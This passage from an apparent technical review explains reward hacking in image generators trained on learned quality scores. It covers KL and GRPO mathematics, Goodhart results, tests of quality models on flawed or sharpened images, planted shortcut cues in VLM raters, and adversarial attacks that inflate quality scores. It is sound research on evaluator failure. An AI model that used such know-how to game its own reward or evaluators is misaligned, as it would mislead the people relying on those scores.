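$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

This curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The simple noise described above cannot produce a peak, and Gao and colleagues attribute the decline after it mainly to extremal Goodhart.

Larger reward models and more training data delayed or reduced the decline. This might be a reason to avoid the smallest quality models, but the experiment used text, and its "true" score came from another model. People might have noticed faults that both models missed.

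Noise can also do damage if its extreme values are large enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus random error. Normally distributed error has only a weak effect. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A correlation over a whole test set barely reflects such a reversal, since the top scores are a small part of the set.

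### How GRPO magnifies trivial differences

GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so images that score 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 and 0.704 get the same four advantages as images that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, even though the gaps between the second set of scores are 200 times as wide.

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces reward hacking in image generators to "illusory advantage", in which normalizing the scores within a group of images magnifies trivial differences between them. The training gradient contains the factor $1/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. When the scores are nearly identical, this factor is large but the score differences are small, so the two effects generally cancel and the update is of ordinary size. As a result, a group with no meaningful differences influences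 training as much as one with a clear winner.

How much harm this does depends on where the small gaps come from. If they are random, the winner will be slightly sharper in one group and slightly softer in the next, and over thousands of groups the pushes mostly cancel. But if the quality model consistently gives an extra 0.001 to the crisper of two equally good images, every group pushes the generator toward crisper images. Groups may also become more uniform as a generator loses diversity, and differences like these would then drive a growing share of the training.

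Wang, Li and colleagues point out that clipping or shrinking the advantages would slow this drift but not remove its cause, because the generator is still rewarded for any increase in score. They instead reward each image according to its win rate in pairwise comparisons.

### What a KL penalty does

The KL penalty is the usual brake, and one can calculate exactly how hard it brakes. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the original generator makes image $x$ for a given prompt, and $\pi(x)$ the probability after training. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, training tries to maximize

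$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) - \beta \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the solution, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) derives it line by line. First, put both terms under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{\pi(x)}$$

The numerator does not sum to one, so divide it by its total $Z$ to get a proper distribution:

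$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Substituting this back gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. At this optimum, each image's probability is its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

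If an over-sharpened style makes up 1% of the original generator's output and scores 0.1 higher than everything else, its multiplier relative to the other images at $\beta = 0.02$ is $e^5$, or about 148. Its share of the output rises to $0.01 \times 148 / (0.99 + 0.01 \times 148)$, or 60%.

| $\beta$ | Multiplier | Share of the over-sharpened style |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 3% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 7% |
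| 0.02 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The share is extremely sensitive to $\beta$ and equally so to the scale of the score. Stretching the score from a 0–1 range to a 1–5 range turns the gap of 0.1 into 0.4 and, at $\beta = 0.1$, raises the share from 3% to 36%. GRPO also changes the scale, because it divides the scores by the group's standard deviation but leaves the penalty unchanged. In a group with a standard deviation of 0.001, a $\beta$ of 0.02 restrains the generator roughly as much as 0.00002 would on the raw score.

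With no penalty, the optimal generator puts all its probability on the top-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward, so the objective itself causes some loss of variety.

These formulas describe the result of training to completion, but most runs stop long before that. In the language-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping early. For a given distance from the original model, the stand-in's score was about the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

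### When staying close is enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty guarantees a good outcome. The answer depends on the tail of the score's error, meaning how quickly extreme errors become rare. If quality and error are independent and both have light tails, loosening the penalty lets true quality grow without limit, assuming that quality has no ceiling. If the error is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the original model and no gain in true quality. It can do this by very occasionally producing an output with an enormous score.

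Many quality models cannot fail in that extreme way, because their scores have a ceiling. CLIP-IQA's score lies between 0 and 1, rating-word models give at most 5, and the LAION predictor takes a weighted sum of a vector of fixed magnitude. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. A bound doesn't prevent the over-sharpened style from reaching 60%, which took a score gap of only 0.1. Their favourable result also doesn't cover the sharpness example, because the error there depends on sharpness and so is not independent of quality.

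Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a guarantee that allows for dependent errors. They call a score a proxy if it correlates with true quality, at some positive $\rho$, on the original model's own outputs. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves true quality lower than it was originally. For a generator that makes one image per prompt, their theorem amounts to

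$$\frac{\Delta Q}{\sigma_Q} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta S}{\sigma_S} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\Delta Q$ and $\Delta S$ are the changes in average quality and average score, and $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of quality and score on the original generator's images. Like KL, the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the generator has moved, but it penalizes large increases in an image's likelihood far more heavily.

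Suppose $\rho = 0.9$, $\sigma_S = 0.05$, and training changes only how often the over-sharpened style appears. If its share grows from 1% to 3%, the theorem guarantees that average quality has fallen by at most about 0.05 standard deviations. If the share grows to 60%, quality could have fallen by as much as 1.6 standard deviations. These bounds hold only if $\rho$ is measured on the generator's own images. A high correlation on ordinary photographs isn't enough, because quality models rank generated images much less accurately.

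Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model, with a larger reward model standing in for true quality. The original model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a well-chosen penalty raised it to 16.81 (KL) or 16.94 (chi-squared). Keeping the model close to the original worked in this test, and having a penalty mattered much more than which divergence it used.

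### Why quality models might be easy to satisfy

None of this explains why a quality model in particular would reward sharpness over content. There are at least four plausible causes, all of which need testing.

A quality model's training pictures may lack the faults that generators produce. Models of technical quality learn mostly from photographs with blur, noise and compression damage, whereas a generator makes hands with six fingers and bicycles whose frames don't join up. A model trained without low-rated examples of such faults is unlikely to learn to score them lower. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When No-Reference Image Quality Models Meet MAP Estimation in Diffusion Latents*, likewise attribute these models' unreliable assessments of naturalness to the limited range of distortions in their training data. If this is the main cause, quality models should score deformed objects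 about as high as sound ones, and retraining on rated examples of generator faults should help a lot.

A single global score can also hide a local fault. Suppose a model averages its patch scores equally and a mangled hand covers 2% of the picture. If that area's score drops from 0.8 to 0, the average falls by only 0.016, which slightly crisper texture everywhere else can offset. Models that weight patches unequally could do better, provided they give the hand a high weight.

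Most quality models don't take the prompt as input. A user who asks for a foggy harbour wants soft edges and low contrast, but a model that scores only the picture may treat them as faults. The same look gets the same score whatever the prompt, which could push a generator towards one style for every request. If this hypothesis is right, the damage should be greatest on prompts that call for blur, grain or muted colour.

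People dislike blurred photographs, so sharpness and ratings may be correlated, and a model that relies heavily on sharpness can predict ratings of photographs accurately. Zhang and colleagues suspect shortcut learning, in which models of similar accuracy rely on cues specific to their datasets. More data of the same kind would not fix this, because the shortcut works on that data too.

### Gradients and scores alone

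Reward backpropagation gives the generator far more detailed information about the quality model than GRPO does. For a 1024 × 1024 colour image, the gradient contains about 3.1 million numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, while GRPO uses one score for the whole image.

Suppose an image has 3.1 million colour values, and each affects the score equally strongly, some upwards and some downwards. Changing every value slightly in the direction that raises the score adds up 3.1 million small gains. If the directions are random, most of the gains and losses cancel, and the typical change in score is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3{,}100{,}000}$, or about 1,800. A method that only tries images and compares their scores is therefore very unlikely to find a faint pixel pattern that raises the score much. It can easily find visible styles that do, because ordinary samples already differ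 in sharpness and colour.

Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking under backpropagation as a kind of adversarial attack, in which small changes to the input produce large changes in the output. They use "sharpness" to mean the steepness of the reward around an image, not the crispness of its edges. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measured how far the reward dropped after a small step against the gradient. Steeper rewards correlated with lower scores from two held-out preference models, PickScore (Pearson r = −0.80) and ImageReward (r = −0.67). This fits their explanation, on which they base their method of flattening the reward. But all three scorers are preference models, and two quantities that both drift during a training run can correlate without one causing the other.

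Hong and colleagues report that earlier work on reinforcement learning for diffusion models also suspected that gradient methods make rewards easier to hack. The calculation above supports this for invisible patterns, but the gradient has to pass through the decoder and the denoising network, which cannot produce every pixel pattern. Training also adjusts weights that all images share, so a trick has to work on many pictures. We have less reason to expect a difference between gradient and score-only methods for visible styles. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, score-only reinforcement learning was enough to make quality decline.

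### The generator's own prior

There is a serious argument that this view is too pessimistic. A strong generator has learned from an enormous number of images, so its prior, the distribution of images it makes before any reward training, gives grotesque images almost no probability. If reward training only shifts probability among plausible images, a flawed quality model might still be good enough to pick the better ones.

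Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this. They started from a flawed photograph and changed its pixels to maximize the score of LIQE, a quality model built on CLIP. This distorted the textures and colours and made the picture look worse than the original. A penalty for departing from the photograph made the changes invisible, but the picture was still no better. They then searched instead over the noise from which Stable Diffusion 2.0 generates the image, keeping the generator's weights frozen. With the same quality model and a penalty for departing from the original, this improved the picture, though its overall colour drifted when they removed the penalty.

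The procedure was repeated with eight quality models, and 25 people compared the resulting pictures in pairs. LIQE ranked first as a guide and also by Spearman correlation on a separate set of rated photographs. CLIP-IQA+ was second by correlation but sixth as a guide, while HyperIQA was seventh by correlation and fourth as a guide. Even MUSIQ, which ranked second as a guide, gave one animal unnaturally thick hairs along its tail. The viewers compared the models' outputs with one another, so the ranking doesn't show how many pictures improved on the original photograph.

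The argument holds best under the conditions of that experiment, which used frozen weights, at most 40 search steps, and a penalty that kept the result close to a real photograph. Reward training changes the weights and therefore the prior.

Even a fixed prior protects much better against very rare failures than against more common ones. At $\beta = 0.02$, a style with an original probability of one in a billion would need a score advantage of about 0.41 to make up half the output, while the over-sharpened style, which starts at 1%, would need only 0.09. Over-sharpened landscapes and lurid sunsets are common among real photographs, so a generator that has learned its prior well can make them too. If the 1% style always scored highest, picking the best of 16 images would already return it about 15% of the time.

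It is also unclear whether a stronger generator exploits the reward less. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one began with better answers and gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. The gap between the reward and the score from the model standing in for human raters was also nearly the same. They tested only those two sizes, and only on text.

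## How frozen quality models score flawed, sharpened and restored images

The simplest way to look for errors in a quality model is to have it score pictures with known faults, without training anything on its scores. This can show that the model sometimes gives a worse picture a better score, but not that a generator would learn to make such pictures in training, because the testers chose which pictures to score.

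### Flawed and clean images for the same prompt

If quality models can't detect deformation because they learned mostly from photographs, they should score a deformed object about as high as a sound one. Hong and colleagues tested this with 202 pairs of generated images. Both images in a pair come from the same prompt, such as "a photo of a bird above a scissors", but human annotators marked one as containing artifacts and the other as free of them. A scorer gets one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie, so random guessing gets about 50%.

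| Scorer | What it judges | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | technical quality | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39.6% |
| LAION predictor | aesthetic quality | 84 | 0 | 118 | 41.6% |
| DeQA-Score | technical quality | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51.5% |
| HPS | human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53.5% |
| ORM | match with the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56.2% |
| Grounding DINO | presence of the named objects | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58.2% |
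| UnifiedReward | quality and match with the prompt | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65.3% |
| ImageReward | human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 | 67.6% |

For comparison, 202 coin tosses give between 87 and 115 heads about 95% of the time. DeQA-Score falls well inside that range, so it did no better than guessing on these pairs. MANIQA and the LAION predictor did worse than guessing, but the LAION result is less certain because one of the eight scorers in the table could easily score that low by chance.

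A model that ignored structure would get about half the pairs right if the two images were otherwise alike. MANIQA got fewer than half right, so something else about the flawed images must have raised their scores. They may have had more edges and texture, for example. Hong and colleagues did not match the pairs for sharpness, colour or amount of detail, so the test can't identify the cause.

These results seem inconsistent with the models' performance on AGIQA-3K, a benchmark of generated images, where DeQA-Score's Spearman correlation with human ratings is 0.729 and MANIQA's is 0.636. At those correlations, DeQA-Score would order about 77% of randomly chosen pairs correctly and MANIQA about 73%, if scores and ratings followed a bivariate normal distribution. But AGIQA-3K mixes the output of generators of very different ability, so many of its pairs contrast a badly blurred image with a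 decent one. Two images for the same prompt that differ mainly in whether an object is deformed are much harder to rank, and they are closer to what a quality model has to rank during GRPO.

Ties matter less for training than wrong rankings. If every image in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the group gives the generator no training signal, whereas a scorer that systematically ranks flawed images higher trains the generator toward flaws. Grounding DINO, an object detector, and ORM, a language model tuned to check a picture against its prompt, gave both images the same score in over 70% of the pairs. When the scores differed, the clean image ranked higher about three-quarters of the time, perhaps because a badly deformed object no longer registers as the object in the prompt.

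The faults are at least detectable from the pixels. Hong and colleagues prompted a general vision-language model to look specifically for artifacts, and it scored the clean image higher in 161 pairs. They do not report whether they also used any of those pairs to tune the prompt, so the figure may be too high.

The test has weaknesses besides its size. Annotators recorded whether an image had artifacts, not how good it looked overall, and some viewers might prefer a striking picture with a slightly bent tennis racket to a dull one without faults. The paper doesn't report how many people annotated the images or how often they agreed. It describes the images only as model-generated. If some came from generators already trained on one of these rewards, that reward would have helped select the faults it was then tested on. HPS, one of the rewards on which Hong and colleagues trained their own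 generators, scored the flawed image higher in all four example pairs that the paper prints, including 0.290 against 0.227 for "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster".

### Sharpness and colour with ratings held fixed

Quality models seem to miss structural faults and might instead reward low-level cues. Computing such a cue takes only arithmetic on pixel values. *FAPE-IR* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a photo-restoration system that estimates blur from how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, and haze partly from colour saturation. The system passes these numbers to a multimodal language model, which names the fault and plans the repair.

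Li, Cai and colleagues found in *Lost in Read-out* (2026) that sharpness alone has a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the human ratings on KonIQ-10k. Sharpness takes no account of what is in the picture, yet it correlates better than NIQE, a complete no-reference measure, which reaches 0.53 on nearly the same test photographs in the *MR-IQA-2* comparison. Colourfulness has almost no correlation with the KonIQ ratings (−0.02).

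A model trained on KonIQ would therefore be foolish to ignore sharpness, and a correlation between its scores and sharpness is no sign of a defect. What matters is whether the scores follow sharpness more closely than people's ratings do. Partial correlation measures this. With $m$ for the model's score, $c$ for the cue and $h$ for the human rating, it is

$$r_{mc \cdot h} = \frac{r_{mc} - r_{mh}\,r_{ch}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{mh}^2)(1 - r_{ch}^2)}}$$

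Suppose a model's scores correlate with people's ratings at 0.9, and sharpness correlates with those ratings at 0.6. If the model responds to sharpness only as much as people do, its scores should correlate with sharpness at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the partial correlation between scores and sharpness, controlling for ratings, is zero. If the scores correlate with sharpness at 0.65, the partial correlation is 0.32, so among photographs people rated equally, the model tends to give sharper ones higher scores. If they correlate at 0.45, the partial correlation is −0.26, and the model tends to give softer ones higher scores.

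*Lost in Read-out* applies this to five vision-language models that had not been trained on quality ratings. The test prompts each model about an image's quality and subtracts its raw output for the word "poor" from its raw output for "good". For comparison, the paper also fits a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's last layer, to the ratings of 2,000 KonIQ photographs. On the KonIQ test photographs, the probes correlated with human ratings at 0.84 to 0.91, compared with 0.54 to 0.80 for the models' own answers.

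With human ratings held fixed, all five models' answers correlated more with colourfulness and less with sharpness than the probes' scores did, both on KonIQ and on Ghadiyaram and Bovik's photographs from mobile devices. For four of the five, the answers also correlated more with scores from the LAION aesthetic predictor, with partial correlations on KonIQ of 0.29 to 0.36, compared with 0.11 to 0.22 for the probes. The models tended to rank vivid pictures that people had rated low near the top, and to rank plainer but well-captured photographs too low.

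The untrained answers appeared to follow sharpness too little, the opposite of the usual worry. A developer who uses an off-the-shelf vision-language model as a quality reward should probably expect lurid colour before excess sharpening. However, the probe used for comparison is itself a model fitted to ratings, much like an ordinary quality model. If it followed sharpness too closely, that alone could explain the result. The paper also calls this analysis exploratory, because the team had fixed only the hypothesis about aesthetic scores before looking at the data.

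The same paper shows that the bias is easy to correct, at least on photographs. The team rewrote one neuron in the last layer so that the answer would track the 2,000 ratings. The partial correlations with colourfulness, sharpness and aesthetic score all moved to within 0.07 of the probes', and the smallest model's correlation with human ratings on KonIQ rose from 0.64 to 0.80. So the models' internal features already contained information about quality, and the errors arose mainly in turning it into "good" or "poor". But the team had to refit the edit for AI-generated images, where it raised the smallest model's correlation on AGIQA-3K from 0.69 to 0.83, so correcting a reward this way would require ratings of generated images.

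Li and colleagues looked for similar patterns in their MR-IQA-2 experiments by plotting six image statistics (luminance, contrast, saturation, sharpness, colourfulness and entropy) against human ratings and against the scores of their KonIQ-trained judge. Across six sets of rated images, both the ratings and the scores generally rose with sharpness. Their relationships with the other five statistics were weaker, curved or inconsistent across sets. Li and colleagues take the similar shape of the human and judge curves as evidence that the judge has learned human-like preferences. This inference is reasonable but limited, because the plots don't hold human ratings fixed, and a judge that gave sharpness somewhat too much weight would produce much the same curves.

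The MR-IQA-2 judge scores each photograph before and after an image editor acts on the quality model's criticism. Among the six statistics, changes in sharpness correlated most strongly and consistently with the rise in the judge's score. Larger changes to the picture also tended to bring larger gains. The Spearman correlation between the gain and the edited picture's LPIPS distance from the original was between 0.37 and 0.56, depending on the dataset. The judge receives one picture at a time, so its score includes no penalty for departing from the original. In one of the paper's examples, the editor turned a night sky into a blue daytime one, and the judge's score went up.

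Li and colleagues had trained the criticizing model to raise this judge's score, so these edits are a biased sample. People did not rate the edited pictures. Many of the photographs were already blurred or noisy, and sharpening a blurred photograph usually improves it.

### Shortcuts that a quality model can learn

Sharpness is hard to study because it is partly a real component of quality. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, avoid this problem by adding cues unrelated to the picture. They used GRPO to train quality models, not generators, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and rewarding predicted ratings close to human ones. The training images came from KADID-10k, a set of deliberately degraded photographs.

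The team added a piece of text to each prompt and left the picture unchanged. They tried four kinds:

- the letter A or B
- a statement that the picture came from a good or a bad source
- an "unverified" preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50
- a neutral sentence, repeated eight times or given once

For each cue, the team trained one model with text that matched the human rating about 90% of the time. The letter A, for example, usually accompanied highly rated pictures. They trained a control model with the text shuffled so that it did not predict the rating. They then tested both models with the cue matching the ratings as before, with the match reversed, and with the cue removed. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the models' scores and the human ratings.

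| Cue | Cue matches ratings | Match reversed | Cue removed | Control model in the same tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A or B | 0.843 | 0.799 | 0.821 | 0.818–0.819 |
| Good or bad source | 0.881 | −0.027 | 0.781 | 0.819–0.823 |
| Preliminary rating | 0.878 | −0.011 | 0.760 | 0.814–0.820 |
| Length of neutral text | 0.891 | 0.594 | 0.827 | 0.822–0.825 |

The model trained on text length would look clearly better than its control on a benchmark with the same cue, with a correlation of 0.891 against 0.822. But its correlation falls to 0.594 when the cue is reversed. Changing only the length of the irrelevant text moved the predicted rating of the same picture by an average of 0.59 points, and changing the statement about the source moved it by 1.36 points.

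A strong shortcut also seems to reduce what a model learns from the pictures. Without the two cues that directly indicated quality, the models that had relied on them scored 0.781 and 0.760, while their controls stayed at about 0.82. The models trained on the other two cues also lost their advantage without them, but still matched their controls. They had apparently learned to judge the pictures as well as the controls did, and used the cue in addition.

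Before any training, the vision-language model already responded to the quality-stating cues, and a high preliminary rating raised its own rating by 0.82 points. After the control runs, which trained it with shuffled cues, the shift was under 0.01. The model had learned to ignore the text because following it no longer helped. By the same logic, a quality model should stop treating more sharpness as always better if its training set includes enough over-sharpened pictures with low ratings. The experiment didn't test this, though, and text in a prompt may be much easier to learn to ignore than a property of the picture.

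That is also the main reason to be cautious about the whole experiment. The planted cue was also unusually reliable, matching the rating 90% of the time, and the tests used only one model size and one set of pictures. They show that a reward for accurate ratings does nothing to discourage a shortcut, but they don't show how much existing quality models use sharpness as one. Over-sharpening is still a fair visual counterpart of the reversed condition, since past a certain point more sharpness means lower quality.

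Some quality models write an explanation before giving a score, but *Of Chains and Gains* gives little reason to expect that explanations from 7-billion-parameter models will reveal a shortcut. The team replaced the model's written reasoning with its reasoning about a different, randomly chosen picture, and then let it produce a score. The untrained model's correlation with the KonIQ ratings fell from 0.761 to 0.078. The correlation barely changed for a version trained on KonIQ to rank pictures correctly, going from 0.921 to 0.917, and fell from 0.910 to 0.871 for one trained to predict the ratings themselves. The trained models evidently take most of their score straight from the picture, so an explanation could praise a picture's composition when the score came from its crisp edges.

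The larger model depended more on its written reasoning. When the team swapped that reasoning, a trained 32-billion-parameter version dropped from 0.819 to 0.393 on KADID-10k, while a 7-billion-parameter version trained the same way dropped only from 0.893 to 0.809.

### Sharpening a finished photograph

The direct way to find out whether a quality model rewards sharpening is to sharpen a photograph and score it again. Unsharp masking, a standard tool in photo editors, does this by subtracting a blurred copy of the picture from the original and adding some of the difference back:

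$$x' = x + \lambda\,(x - \text{blur}(x))$$

A row of pixels that crosses an edge might have brightness values 50, 50, 50, 150, 150, 150. If the blur averages each pixel with its two neighbours and $\lambda$ is 0.6, the row becomes 50, 50, 30, 170, 150, 150. The jump at the edge grows from 100 to 140, so any measure based on differences between neighbouring pixels goes up. The filter has darkened one side of the edge and brightened the other without adding any information about the scene. At high strength, these dark and bright lines become visible halos.

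*Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that unsharp masking can raise scores from learned no-reference models such as MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA. Modest sharpening often improves a soft photograph, so a higher score isn't necessarily a mistake. But the paper also shows unnatural-looking restorations, some over-sharpened and others crowded with invented texture, that get high scores.

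The examples are hand-picked, so they show that this happens but not how often. A better test would sharpen many photographs in small steps and collect human ratings at each step. That would show how far each model's score keeps rising past the sharpness people prefer, which is what a developer most needs to know before using the model as a reward.

The way software shrinks a picture can noticeably change its quality score. Good resizing code smooths the picture first, a step called anti-aliasing, because simply dropping pixels leaves jagged edges and can turn fine stripes into false bands. Yu and colleagues found that including or omitting this step affected the scores. Scoring code often resizes a picture before passing it to the network, so two teams that use the same quality model as a reward, but with different resizing code, may in effect be training on different rewards.

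Photographs with intentional blur cause a related problem. A portrait taken with a wide aperture has a soft background, and a passing cyclist may be blurred by movement while the street behind is sharp. Yu and colleagues give examples in which quality models give higher scores to restored versions with more fine detail throughout, including in areas that should be soft. Sometimes the restored version scores higher than the real, undamaged photograph. The higher score could be deserved if the real photograph had minor faults. But where the blur is part of the scene, a restoration model that reproduced the photograph perfectly would score lower than one that sharpened the background.

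The preference for sharp backgrounds may come partly from the raters, since KonIQ's crowd workers marked down some pictures for a shallow depth of field. A quality model that penalizes such pictures is predicting its raters' scores correctly, so better training on the same ratings would not remove the penalty.

### Restored photographs from three generations of methods

The evidence from restored photographs is not all negative. Yu and colleagues scored the output of many restoration methods on SRIQA, a benchmark with 100 source images, and grouped the methods into three generations:

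- **Methods trained for pixel accuracy** try to match the original pixel by pixel. Many different originals could have produced the same damaged photograph, and the safest guess is close to their average, so fine texture comes out smooth.
- **GAN-based methods** train against a second network that tries to tell restored pictures from real ones, which forces them to produce convincing detail.
- **Diffusion-based methods** start from a large image generator and can rebuild whole structures, such as the features of a face.

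MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA scores all rose steadily from one generation of methods to the next, and Yu and colleagues' example images improve in the same order. The full-reference metrics matched this order less well. PSNR and SSIM gave higher scores to the oldest, smoothest results, and LPIPS ranked GAN-based methods above diffusion-based ones.

This is a success for the no-reference models, but two things weaken it as evidence that their scores track quality. First, each generation also produced more fine detail than the one before, so a model that only rewarded fine detail would show the same upward trend. Second, the scores influenced which methods succeeded. Researchers who keep the variant with the best MUSIQ score are optimizing for MUSIQ, though much more slowly than a training run does. Yu and colleagues examined 26 restoration papers published between 2014 and 2025. Of the papers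 that appeared after each quality model became available, 55% reported MUSIQ scores, 67% MANIQA and 75% CLIP-IQA. Only five of the 26 included a study with human viewers.

Newer methods do worse than older ones on some kinds of picture. In a viewer study by Yu and colleagues, people rated SUPIR, a diffusion-based method, at least as good as HAT, which has no diffusion generator, in 83.5% of comparisons overall. But they rated HAT at least as good as SUPIR in 77.7% of comparisons on hand-drawn pictures and 66.6% on cartoons and comics. SUPIR tends to distort drawn lines and shapes. A developer who chose between the two methods by average score or overall viewer preference would miss this.

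Invented content is even harder for a no-reference model to detect. SeeSR, a diffusion-based restoration model, predicts words for the contents of a damaged photograph and uses them to guide the repair. In one example from *SRSR* (Chen, Abdolshah and colleagues, 2025), the predicted words included "camouflage", and SeeSR generated camouflage patterns where there should have been stones. Chen and colleagues note that the result looks plausible. Without the original, a quality model can only assess how well the pattern is rendered, so it can't detect that the camouflage replaced stones.

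SRSR addresses this by limiting each word's influence to the part of the picture it refers to. It discards words that it can't locate with confidence, and turns off text guidance in areas without a matching word. Chen and colleagues report the benefits mainly with full-reference metrics. Against seven other methods, SRSR had the best PSNR and SSIM on all three test sets, and the best LPIPS and DISTS (another full-reference metric) on the two sets of real photographs. Full-reference metrics suit this kind of error, because a comparison with the original will show that stones have turned into fabric. However, PSNR and SSIM still favour smooth results.

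Despite the title of their paper, Yu and colleagues want to keep quality models. They accept that automatic scores make results reproducible and comparable across papers, and that developers could hardly tune a system or run large-scale training without them. Human studies are slow and expensive, and their results vary with the viewers, their culture and the setting. In medical imaging and remote sensing, accuracy matters more than visual preference. Yu and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for different kinds of scene and damage, and relying on blind comparisons by human viewers for claims about how good the pictures look.

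They also suspect that quality models have fallen behind the systems they assess. MUSIQ has 27 million parameters, and the usual sets of rated images contain from about a thousand to a few hundred thousand pictures. HYPIR, a recent restoration model, has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 20 million high-quality images. Yu and colleagues see Q-Align and DeQA-Score, which build on large language models, as a promising step towards closing the gap. Size alone doesn't seem to be enough, however. DeQA-Score is far larger than MUSIQ, but it was trained on some of the same photographs as the smaller models and failed to distinguish flawed images from clean ones in Hong and colleagues' test.

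## Adversarial perturbation of quality models

Testing a frozen model on chosen pictures finds only the errors that the testers thought to look for. A search algorithm can find others automatically. It starts from an ordinary photograph and adjusts the pixels to change the predicted quality as much as possible without visibly changing the picture. Because the picture looks the same to people, its true quality is the same, and any change in the score is error. Researchers call the change to the pixels an adversarial perturbation. It shows how badly a model can fail, which a correlation with human ratings can't show because it measures average performance.

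### Finding a change that people cannot see

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, wrote the search as an optimization problem:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \Big[-D(x, x_0) + \lambda\,\big(f(x) - q_0\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $x_0$ is the original photograph, $q_0$ is the rating people gave it, $f$ is the quality model, and $D$ is a full-reference metric that compares the altered picture $x$ with $x_0$. The first term keeps the picture close to the original, the second pushes the model's score away from $q_0$ in either direction, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

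No formula reliably predicts which changes people can see, so the team asked people. They ran the search with 32 values of $\lambda$ for each photograph and showed the results to 15 participants, who saw the original and the altered version for one second each and judged whether they looked different. A change counted as invisible if participants failed to tell the images apart 75% of the time. Among the versions that passed, the team kept the one whose predicted score had moved the most. Nearly all the pixel changes were smaller than 4 steps on the usual 255-step scale. (Participants with more than a second to look might have noticed more.)

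Zhang and colleagues tested BRISQUE, which relies on hand-designed image statistics; CORNIA, which compares patches with a learned codebook; and two neural networks, Ma19 and UNIQUE. On 12 original photographs, all four models had Spearman correlations of at least 0.90 with human ratings. When the 12 altered copies were added, the correlations fell to between 0.01 and 0.24 for BRISQUE, CORNIA and Ma19, and below zero for UNIQUE. The exact values depended on which of four full-reference metrics served as $D$. Half of the 24 pictures were included because the search had made the model fail on them, so these correlations don't indicate how often a model errs on ordinary pictures.

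### A benchmark of 15 models

In 2023, Antsiferova and colleagues applied nine attacks (methods of finding perturbations) to 15 no-reference models. All nine are designed to raise the model's score, which is also what a generator is trained to do. Six search separately for each image, and the other three train a single pattern, called a universal adversarial perturbation, to add to every image. The team put all the models' scores on a common scale, with the unaltered images scoring from 0 to 1.

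The table shows nine of the models. The last two columns give results for one per-image attack and one universal attack, measured by energy distance, which compares the whole distributions of scores before and after an attack. A negative value means the scores fell.

| Model | Average gain, all attacks | Shift, per-image search | Shift, universal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.104 | 1.403 | −0.390 |
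| NIMA | 0.170 | 1.203 | −0.024 |
| RankIQA | 0.184 | 1.063 | 0.295 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.256 | 0.836 | 0.632 |
| MDTVSFA (video) | 0.279 | 1.011 | 0.756 |
| SPAQ | 0.671 | 1.514 | 0.605 |
| Linearity | 0.683 | 1.284 | 1.022 |
| VSFA (video) | 0.899 | 2.054 | 1.151 |
| FPR | 2.591 | 3.344 | 1.705 |

FPR's score rose by an average of about two and a half times the original range. MANIQA had the smallest average gain, and Antsiferova and colleagues list it among the models that are safer to use. Its average was low partly because the universal patterns trained to raise its score lowered it on the test images, which offset some of the gain from other attacks. Against the per-image search in the table, MANIQA ranked only 12th of 15, while CLIP-IQA ranked first.

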